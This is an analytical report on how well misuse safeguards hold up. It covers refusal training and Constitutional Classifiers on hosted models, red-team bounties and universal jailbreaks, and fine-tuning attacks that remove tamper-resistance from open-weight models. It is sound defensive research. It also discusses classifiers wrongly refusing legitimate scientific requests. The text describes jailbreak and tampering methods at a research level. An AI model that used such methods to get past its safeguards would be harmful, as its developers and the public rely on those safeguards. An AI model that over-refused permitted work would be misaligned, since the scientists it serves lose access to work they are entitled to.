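*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that openly releasing models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-guarded closed models had this ability. The same essay argues that open models might reduce larger risks from later AI systems by speeding up safety research and making the public more aware of AI. The estimate is a personal judgement, and the benefits are at least as hard to quantify.

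However, the formula assumes that attackers know which model is easiest to misuse, when in practice they have to search. FAR.AI describes this search as a race in which a refused attacker may find a weak model, but may first settle for something less severe or attract the attention of security staff. The formula also counts only models that are capable enough for the attack. If only two or three hosted models have the necessary abilities, good safeguards on those models cover all the attacker's options, at least until other models catch up.

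Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the forecast *AI 2027*, has suggested that it may not matter if open-weight models catch up. By the time one could help terrorists build a biological weapon, governments and companies might have far stronger closed systems that could discover the group or limit the damage. He is not confident of this. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, objects that such a defence seems to require worldwide surveillance of people who use open models. The essay argues that no country could realistically introduce this surveillance alone, and that closed models are not far enough ahead to make up for the lack of it. The objection is hard to dismiss because open-weight models are only months behind.

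### Who pays for a safeguard

A safeguard may work well and still go unused. The developer bears its costs, because it must build and run the safeguard and loses customers when it blocks harmless requests. Most of the benefit goes to the people an attack would have hurt. Unless the developer has to answer for that harm, it has a financial reason to provide less protection than society would want. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality, and pollution is the usual example.

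Suppose, again with invented figures, that a classifier costs a developer $10 million a year, mainly in lost business, and prevents $50 million of expected harm to others. Society gains a net $40 million. If lawsuits and bad publicity would make the developer bear only a tenth of the harm, the classifier saves it $5 million, so a developer that considered only its profits would leave the classifier out.

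FAR.AI's results fit this account. Every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack that already had a defence, and other frontier developers were already using the necessary methods in their products. The poor results for some models therefore came at least partly from the companies' decisions rather than a lack of knowledge.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a related problem with testing. A developer that finds its model producing dangerous text can fix the model and avoid bad press. But if its testers show that the model is useful for hacking in ways no safeguard can prevent, the developer has to admit it is knowingly releasing a model with these uses. It may prefer not to find out, which is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor want outside groups to lead these tests.

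Competition from less careful developers further weakens the incentive to protect models. OpenAI and Anthropic both raise this concern in their policies. Even so, the two best-protected models in FAR.AI's test came from companies that no law had required to reach that standard. Reputation, the views of staff and the prospect of stricter laws may all have played a part. The incentive argument therefore explains why protection is so uneven better than it explains why any company would have none. Law can strengthen the incentive directly, by requiring a minimum level of protection or by making developers bear more of the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest starting by requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse.

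### Buying time

If a safeguard delays misuse by only months, its value depends largely on what people do in that time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner (2025) calls the time it takes widely available models to catch up with the most advanced ones an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare for it.

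Toner argues that training the best model of the day becomes more expensive over time, but reaching any fixed level of performance quickly becomes cheaper. Within a couple of years, a gaming laptop can often run something that once needed a world-class computing cluster. The ability to help a novice hack a power grid is a fixed level of capability, so controls on it would have to cover more and more people and machines. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until officials had to watch anyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of it.

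In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) likewise argue that limiting the spread of AI also holds back beneficial uses and becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They recommend also pursuing societal adaptation, which means reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by putting safeguards on hosted models and delaying open releases, so that a capability becomes widely available later. Evaluators can lengthen it by giving earlier warning of the capability, for example with trials that measure uplift. Toner supports both, but opposes trying to keep such capabilities out of circulation indefinitely.

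A delay has some value even if nobody uses it to prepare, because some attackers will be caught, lose interest or run out of money while they wait. More patient attackers will strike later, and the delay prevents harm from them only if defences have improved by then. For example, a six-month delay is much more useful if hospitals repair their software during it.

For cyberattacks, Toner suggests helping critical infrastructure operators rework their security, putting the best models into defensive tools before attackers have equivalent models, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, her list includes screening DNA orders, broad-spectrum vaccines and antivirals, stockpiles of protective equipment, and better disease monitoring. She offers these as a sketch and says experts would choose better measures. Most of these measures would also help against attacks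 and epidemics that have nothing to do with AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan reach a similar conclusion in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They argue that restricting access to advanced models gains a few months at most, so the urgent task is to strengthen likely targets such as schools, hospitals and small government agencies. Governments have been slow to do this, they say, because it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many bodies, whereas a government can restrict an AI company by executive decision alone. Restrictions without preparation could leave society badly exposed if a cheaper way of training models suddenly made the restrictions useless.

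Toner accepts that the strategy could fail. AI might advance so fast that several new threats arrive together, or a new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. Preparation might also take longer than the buffer lasts, as the missed deadline for revising the American framework on DNA screening suggests.

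## Red-team tests of refusal training and classifiers on hosted models

Developers and government institutes use red-teaming, in which testers attack a system as a real attacker might, to estimate how long a safeguard would delay misuse. On hosted models they mostly test refusal training and classifiers, often together, because companies use both on the same model.

### Refusal training

A newly pretrained model continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to refuse. Developers usually train it to refuse in three steps:

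1. They collect harmful and harmless requests and pair each with a good response, which for a harmful request is a refusal.
2. They fine-tune the model on these pairs, which makes it more likely to respond in the same way to similar requests.
3. They have the model answer many more requests, score the answers with human or automated graders, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

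None of these steps rewards the model for losing knowledge. The chemistry behind a question about a poison also helps with a student's homework, so removing it would make the model worse at harmless requests. Training mainly makes the model more likely to refuse requests that resemble the harmful ones in its training examples. This helps explain why fine-tuning can remove refusals from an open-weight model.

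A jailbroken model can give answers nearly as good as those of an unprotected model. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says this was true of the universal jailbreaks its testers had found. Some jailbreaks, however, make a model less accurate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, which normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. Its score fell to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

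Jailbreaks reduce the accuracy of more capable models less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured their accuracy on five sets of science questions. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning effort lost only 7.7%. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to count on this loss when they argue that a model is safe. However, the questions were multiple-choice, and in a preliminary test on a longer task, some jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average, so jailbreaks may still hinder work with many steps.

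Refusal training alone stopped few jailbreaks in early 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers blocked only 14% of 10,000 jailbreak prompts generated by the company. Training has improved since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies used different prompts, so these results can't be used to tell whose model is better protected. Even at 91.5%, about one request in 12 gets through, and an attacker can try again.

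### How Constitutional Classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic builds its Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate models that check the main model's inputs and outputs. The "constitution" is a list of rules, in ordinary language, about what the classifiers should allow and block. For chemical weapons, for example, they should allow an explanation of high-school chemistry and block advice on purifying restricted chemicals.

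The classifiers learn these rules from examples, and they need far more than people could easily write. So a model without refusal training generates requests for each category in the rules, together with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs then translate and reword the examples, and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers add many ordinary requests so that the classifiers do not learn to block every mention of a chemical. If a new danger appears, the researchers can change the rules and generate new examples.

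The input classifier reads each request, and the output classifier reads the answer as the main model produces it. After every token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer.

The threshold determines which kind of mistake is more common. Suppose that a harmful answer scores 0.7 and a harmless one about vaccines scores 0.6. A threshold of 0.65 separates them correctly, but a threshold of 0.5 blocks both and one of 0.8 lets both through. Across millions of conversations, the scores of harmful and harmless answers overlap, so no threshold avoids both kinds of mistake. For one version, Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within limits on false positives, including an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on a public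 collection of longer conversations.

### The 2025 tests

Sharma and colleagues tested two main versions of the system, and their best-known results come from both. Human red-teamers attacked a prototype that was too strict for normal use, blocking about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The figures showing little extra computation and few refusals come from automated tests of a later version.

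Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype over two months, and 183 of them actively took part. They were offered up to $15,000 to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper's best estimate of the total effort is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Its headline figure of "over 3,000" hours reflects the low end of that range.

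In this test, "no universal jailbreak" meant that none of the 113 submitted reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The prototype still revealed some harmful information, and nine reports met the half-detail standard on more than six questions. When the researchers required the same detail as from an unprotected model, no report met the standard on more than five questions, and no participant met it on more than six, even with all their reports combined.

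Grading may have made the prototype look weaker than it was. Sharma and colleagues think many of the higher-scoring answers exploited the automated grader and would have been much less useful than their scores suggest. However, they also discounted one apparent universal jailbreak because it depended on a software fault, though a real attacker could have used that fault too. The fault let part of an answer through after the classifier had flagged it.

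Partial answers are less useful for a weapon that takes many steps to make. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this by assuming that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a ten-step process is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult. It also leaves out attackers who retry a failed step or find the missing answer elsewhere, so the real chance could be much higher.

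In automated tests of the later version, classifiers cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which was not statistically significant, though the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also required 23.7% more computing.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a Claude model protected by classifiers for a week in February 2025. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic decided that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that worked on every question. Another participant's approach was a borderline case because it needed substantial changes for some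 questions.

Two conditions made the challenge easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automated grader when they had succeeded, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the model's instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a live service it could have investigated suspicious users and repaired weaknesses. Even so, the challenge produced a universal jailbreak with no more effort than the earlier bounty programme, which produced none. A few thousand hours without a universal jailbreak are therefore weak evidence that none exists.

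### The 2026 successor

Further testing revealed a weakness in the original design. The output classifier did not see the user's request, so it could miss answers whose harm was clear only from that request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the preceding conversation. The new classifier was more robust but cost about 50% more to run.

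To reduce computation, they divided the work into two stages. A small classifier screened every conversation and sent the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a stronger classifier. The first stage could err toward flagging harmless conversations because a flag led only to further screening, not to a refusal.

In the final system, a probe replaces the small classifier. While a model writes, it produces large sets of numbers called activations, and the probe is a simple formula that estimates from them whether the conversation is harmful. It adds almost no cost because the model has already done most of the computing. The probe sends about 5.5% of conversations to the stronger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

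final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers attack each design with eight questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's to more than five of the questions.

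| Design | Computing cost (original design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original two classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new design cuts the classifiers' computing about 29-fold relative to the original design, and by the often-quoted 40-fold relative to the exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new design adds roughly 1% to the computing for Claude Opus 4. The company also compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% it reported in 2025. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the original design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the new design accounts for little of that improvement.

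Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning that none of them got it to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. In the same kind of test, red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks for the original design, after 27 hours on average, and one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none for the two-stage version without a probe, but experts outside the bounty programme found some with considerable effort and automated tools.

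The evidence that the final system is more robust than the original is also weaker than the table suggests. At the original's rate of 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 on average. If the findings are independent, there is still about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence for the cost savings is much stronger because it does not depend on a handful of events.

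In February 2026, a month after the paper on the new design, UK AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Zhu and colleagues then used it on three Claude models and checked the results with Anthropic's latest deployed classifier. Of 25 harmful biology requests, 92% to 100% got past the classifier, depending on the model. In separate tests on science questions, the attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. The bypass rate is a less direct measure than the eight questions in the bounty programme, because the researchers did not grade how much harmful detail the answers contained. Still, the results show that a skilled team could get past classifiers that had withstood most human red-teamers, with little loss in the model's abilities.

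### False positives at scale

A low error rate can still produce many mistakes on a popular service. Suppose a company receives 100 million requests a day and one in 100,000 comes from someone seeking help with a weapon (both figures are invented). Its classifiers refuse 0.05% of all requests, the same rate as Anthropic's final system, and catch 95% of the attackers' requests.

| Kind of request | Number a day |
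|---|---|
| All requests | 100,000,000 |
| Refused requests | 50,000 |
| Attackers' requests that the classifiers refuse | 950 |
| Harmless requests that the classifiers refuse | 49,050 |
| Attackers' requests that get through | 50 |

The classifiers wrongly refuse fewer than one harmless request in 2,000, yet about 98% of the requests they refuse are harmless because attackers are so rare. At a refusal rate of 0.38%, the company would refuse about 379,000 harmless requests a day, and at the prototype's 44% it would refuse 44 million.

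These mistakes affect some users more than others, which an average across all traffic doesn't show. If one request in 200 concerns advanced biology or chemistry, and all the false positives are among those requests, the safeguards would wrongly block about a tenth of the requests from scientists in these fields.

So many refusals also make it hard to find the attackers. The company would need more than 200 full-time staff to spend two minutes on each refused request. It could concentrate on accounts with repeated refusals, as Anthropic suggests, but a virologist's account would probably have many refusals too.

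Better classifiers can reduce these errors, but they still lack the context that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Anthropic gives the example of professional security testers, who imitate attackers and differ from them mainly in having permission. The company expected Fable 5's classifiers to block much of this testing until it could better limit access to people it trusted.

### How long UK AISI's experts need

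UK AISI has tested the safeguards of several companies, often with their cooperation. By December 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, but the time its experts needed had risen sharply for some models. In tests of biological misuse safeguards on two leading models released six months apart, they broke the first in 10 minutes with a jailbreak that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required developing a new jailbreak. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to do the same.

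This progress is uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, by Xander Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, compares how long different targets took to jailbreak. One recent model took about five hours for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Between companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Biology is better defended partly because companies have built classifiers specifically for it. UK AISI adds that companies can more easily block kinds of requests that have few harmless uses. Even in well-defended areas, models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

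More capable models are not much harder to break. UK AISI used data from a public competition to compare models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack. The scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies notes that more capable models tended to be slightly more resistant, but the effect was small compared with the 40-fold difference between the two models released six months apart. He attributes most of the improvement to companies' investment in safeguards.

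UK AISI continued to find universal jailbreaks in 2026. The Decoder reports that the institute's experts took six hours to develop one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. In Davies's example, jailbreaking a model for harms other than biological misuse took 10 minutes. The longer time for GPT-5.5 suggests that companies have extended strong safeguards to cover cyberattacks, although the models and tests were different.

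Tests of the next model, GPT-5.6, had a similar result. Penligent, a security company, says in its account of OpenAI's system card that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and took measures against them, but UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. OpenAI reports that it had also used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search for universal jailbreaks automatically.

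OpenAI argues that one successful jailbreak doesn't necessarily lead to severe harm, because its safeguards can still stop the attacker at a later step. That is a reasonable argument against assuming that every forbidden answer will cause severe harm. It is less persuasive for the jailbreaks UK AISI found in GPT-5.6, because they kept working throughout long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them.

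### Different results for the same model

FAR.AI's tests of hosted models in July 2026 were more reassuring for OpenAI. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak methods on each model, and another 500 that experts had put together. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas. They found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.5, although UK AISI's experts had broken GPT-5.5 in six hours.

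Both results for GPT-5.5 can be correct. OpenAI updated its safeguards after UK AISI's test, which may have closed the weakness. Timm and colleagues also used attacks fixed in advance and deliberately left out methods that adapt to how a particular model responds, whereas UK AISI's experts develop new attacks for the system they are testing. The success of UK AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers suggests that tailoring attacks in this way can make a big difference.

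The testers' skill affected the results for weaker models too. Timm and colleagues found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 among the random combinations and 385 among the smaller set that experts had chosen. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the numbers were 18 and 231. At the success rate of the random combinations, finding one for Gemini would cost about $278. Grok 4.5 was safer than Grok 4.3 only in biology, where experts found 10 universal jailbreaks for the older version and none for the newer one. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3, or more so.

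A failed search provides limited evidence even about the attacks it covers. If 1,000 attacks are chosen at random from a pool and none works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the pool would work. Timm and colleagues estimate that their methods can produce more than 100 million combinations. Even if their 1,000 attempts were a simple random sample of these and none worked, the pool could still contain nearly 300,000 universal jailbreaks, and the result would provide no evidence about other methods. FAR.AI's figure of more than $14,000 for the strongest models is therefore only a minimum.

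Red-teaming therefore provides stronger evidence when it finds a bypass than when it doesn't. If a team breaks a system in six hours, a bypass exists, and an equally skilled team with the same access could probably find one in a similar time. If the team fails, the test shows only that these people did not find what they counted as a bypass with the methods and time they had. Bypassing the system can also become easier after the test if somebody publishes a working jailbreak, as UK AISI's 10-minute result shows, or harder if the company repairs the weakness. To keep old weaknesses from returning, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds.

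A regulator could require a model to withstand a particular test, though it could not verify that the model has no jailbreaks. For example, FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which Timm and colleagues published with their results, requires a model to resist a defined set of widely available attacks in the five areas. Several leading models do not meet the standard, even though it leaves out adaptive attacks like the one that got past Anthropic's classifiers.

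## Fine-tuning tests of safeguards in open-weight models

Red-teamers who test a hosted model can only send it requests, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also retrain it. To test whether safeguards survive retraining, researchers fine-tune a protected model as an attacker would, then measure how readily it helps with harmful requests or how much hazardous knowledge it shows.

Ordinary refusal training fails these tests quickly. Casper and colleagues report that dozens of steps of harmful fine-tuning have consistently been enough to undo the leading methods of safety training. Each step adjusts the weights once, after the model has processed a small batch of examples, so dozens of steps are a tiny fraction of the training that produced the model. Refusal training is easy to undo partly because it leaves the model's knowledge in place.

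Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless data and found that the models became more willing to answer harmful requests and lost little of their ability. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own paperwork may therefore weaken the safeguards without noticing. A defence that prevents this is useful even if a determined attacker can still remove it.

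### Tamper-resistant training

Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, is a method for making safeguards harder to remove. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed it by having the model undergo simulated attacks during training. It assumes an attacker who will not spend a large fraction of what it would cost to train the model from scratch. In the main experiments, training had five stages:

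1. The researchers gave the model an ordinary safeguard, in this case unlearning, so that it answered questions on a hazardous subject little better than by guessing.
2. They attacked a copy of the model with 64 steps of fine-tuning.
3. They measured how far the attacked copy was from the result they wanted.
4. They adjusted the original model so that a similar attack would achieve less, while keeping its performance on ordinary text close to what it had been.
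5. They repeated stages 2 to 4 with other simulated attacks, for 750 rounds in all.

In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × E[L_safety(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × L_useful(θ)

attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E means the average over the attacks used in training. L_safety is a penalty that is high when the attacked model has regained the hazardous ability. L_useful is high when the model, before any attack, predicts ordinary text badly or processes it very differently from the original model. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts, and Tamirisa and colleagues used 4 and 1 for biology. Without the second penalty, the easiest solution would be to fill the model with random numbers, which would remove its useful abilities along with the hazardous one.

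The choice of L_safety mattered a great deal. An earlier approach tried to make the attacker's training error as large as possible. Models trained that way produced huge errors in the first few steps of an attack, but the attack then recovered and succeeded. TAR instead rewards uncertainty, which spreads the attacked model's predictions about hazardous text over many possible words. In training, this eventually held back the simulated attacks from start to finish.

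Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and then attacked it in up to 26 ways, by default for 500 steps each. They varied the data, the length of training and other settings, and included attacks they had not used in TAR's training. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions test expert knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge, rather than testing dangerous knowledge directly. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

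| Hazardous subject | Unprotected model | TAR before attack | TAR after attacks (average) | Best other defence after attacks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

The other defences lost most of their effect, while TAR kept the model's accuracy close to chance. But TAR also lowered accuracy on questions about other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, and it was much less effective at preserving the model's refusals. After five attacks, jailbreaks succeeded against the TAR model 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR's resistance varied against some kinds of fine-tuning, but expected later work to fix this easily.

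### The re-evaluation of December 2024

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested an earlier release of TAR and another defence, RepNoise. RepNoise trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful material resembles random noise. Its developers had reported that a model trained this way still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues tested models published by each defence's developers, and used only the kinds of attack that the defence was meant to withstand.

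Repeating the original tests was enough to change the results. The RepNoise tests had always presented the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues let the order vary and ran each test five times. In two settings, the worst of the five runs made the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected one. They also repeated three of the attacks on TAR. The original paper had reported that two failed completely and the third raised accuracy on the biology questions to about 45%. In the new tests, the highest accuracy across five runs exceeded 60% for each attack, close to the unprotected model's score.

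Other small changes had similar effects. Attacks on both defences became more reliable when the researchers used a standard software package instead of the developers' own code. Presenting the questions slightly differently raised the first TAR model's accuracy from about 25% to more than 45% before any fine-tuning, so the model had kept more of its hazardous knowledge than the original test showed.

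TAR's developers then independently released a second model to correct a fault in the training data. The new model no longer had this weakness, but it often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Qi and colleagues found that it had also lost abilities unrelated to biology.

| Test | Original model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (multiple choice) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
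| School mathematics | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Writing computer code | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (a general test) | 22.2% | 32.2% |

The general-knowledge test, which Tamirisa and colleagues had used to measure TAR's side effects, shows a moderate loss. The mathematics score shows that the model was close to unusable for some work. The last row shows that the model had also become more willing to answer other kinds of harmful request, possibly because the new training had undone some of its refusal training.

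Qi and colleagues also doubt that either TAR or RepNoise removed the targeted knowledge. Fine-tuning on data unrelated to weapons largely restored the TAR model's score on the biology questions, and fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's harmful answers. Unrelated training could hardly restore knowledge that had been removed. TAR seems to have worked partly by disrupting the first steps of retraining, which gives much weaker protection than removing the knowledge would.

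According to Qi and colleagues, an earlier version of the TAR paper reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In the version published at a conference in 2025, Tamirisa and colleagues reported only "hundreds of steps". According to Casper and colleagues, the best resistance that outside testers have confirmed for any method is also several hundred steps. Developers of defences often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. These counts are hard to compare with counts of steps, because one step can cover dozens of examples. At 64 examples a step, 300 steps amount to 19,200 examples.

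### Why durability is hard to measure

An attacker needs only one success, and can keep the altered model that works best. The relevant result is therefore the safeguard's worst against any attack someone might try, and no test can cover all of those. An average can hide the worst result even among the attacks that were tested. The earlier TAR paper reported an average over 28 attacks, of which 20 were versions of the same approach on the same data. Only two were of the most effective type, which largely broke the safeguard.

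Suppose, as an invented example, that 26 of 28 attacks leave a model's accuracy at 25%, the level of random guessing, and the other two restore it to 70%. An attacker who tries all 28 gets a model with 70% accuracy, even though the average of about 28% makes the defence look successful.

Random variation between runs makes the problem worse. If an attack works in only one run out of five, the defence will probably hold in a single test. Someone who repeats the attack ten times has about an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8^10), assuming that the runs are independent. Repeating the attack is cheap if a run costs only tens of dollars.

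Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make narrower claims, as manufacturers of safes do. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for a model would specify the kinds of attack, the computing budget and the number of attempts it had withstood. A regulator could check such a rating, but it would be less useful than a safe's, because the owner of a safe can arrange for a guard to arrive within 15 minutes, while nobody will interrupt someone fine-tuning a model on their own computer.

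### Two benchmarks from 2026

TamperBench deals with several of these problems by searching for the worst case. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, some imitating accidental damage and others imitating deliberate damage. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result. Each attacked model received a harmfulness score between 0 and 1, based on whether it complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were.

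The researchers counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by at most a tenth. Without this limit, an attack could appear to succeed by producing a model that complies with every request but has too little knowledge to be of much use to an attacker. When they maximised harmfulness alone, the score of one model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test.

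All 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Most of the 21 were small, but the researchers also ran preliminary tests on two larger ones. Under the same type of attack, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-parameter counterpart, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for its smaller counterpart. In this limited comparison, the larger models were no harder to tamper with, and their answers would be more useful to an attacker.

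Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. In the worst case, TAR reduced harmfulness the most, by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But even before any attack, it scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers that weren't in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. Another defence, CRL, preserved the model's abilities but made no real difference against deliberate attacks. However, it reduced average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, so it offers some protection against users weakening safeguards by accident.

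Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to each of three models. On the two models that had already had safety training, four of the defences left average harmfulness under deliberate attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level. Two others badly damaged the Llama models' abilities and still left them harmful after attack. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. These defences were meant to preserve refusals, and the benchmark did not test models whose developers had filtered hazardous material from the training data.

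Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measure what happens during an attack as well as at its end. Their reason is that a model whose safeguard lasts 400 steps is harder to misuse than one whose safeguard fails after 50, even if both end up in the same state. They fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps. At each test, they multiplied two numbers:

resistance(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

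Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong after t steps, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The final score is the area under the curve of safety times capability, which equals the average of that product over the whole attack when the attack's length is scaled to 1. Because the two are multiplied, a model cannot score well if it is safe but useless.

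| Version of Llama with about 8 billion parameters | TamperTest score |
|---|---|
| Latent adversarial training (LAT) | 0.321 |
| No added defence (the slightly newer Llama 3.1) | 0.316 |
| Representation rerouting (RR) | 0.297 |
| TAR | 0.145 |

TAR ranked last of the eleven models. The paper's text gives a different score for it, 0.161, which would not change the ranking. Its safety figure was very high at 0.917, but a model that guessed every answer would get only 0.75. TAR therefore did worse than guessing, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Its capability figure was 0.144. Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini had the highest score, 0.358, despite having no special defence against tampering. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully selected training data may be the reason.

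TamperTest is better at exposing useless models than at ranking good defences. Each test used only 100 questions, so an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The difference between LAT and no defence is far too small to be meaningful given that margin, and the two models started from different versions of Llama. The score also treats capability lost during an attack as a failure of the defence, although a developer might want a defence that ruins the model as soon as someone tampers with it. TamperBench better reflects an attacker's goal because it looks for the most harmful model that still works.

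In both benchmarks, the defence with the strongest original results protects a model mostly by damaging it. Casper and colleagues describe a general pattern in which methods that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to make the model lose much of its knowledge and fluency. They suggest starting tamper-resistant training earlier, perhaps during pretraining, and simulating a wider range of attacks, but they consider it possible that training a finished model can never deeply remove some kinds of knowledge. Their realistic goal is still to make tampering "sufficiently onerous".

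This affects what a law could demand. If an open-weight model were dangerous without its refusals, none of the defences in TamperBench would let its developer meet the commitment in the European code of practice to make models robust against fine-tuning attacks.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

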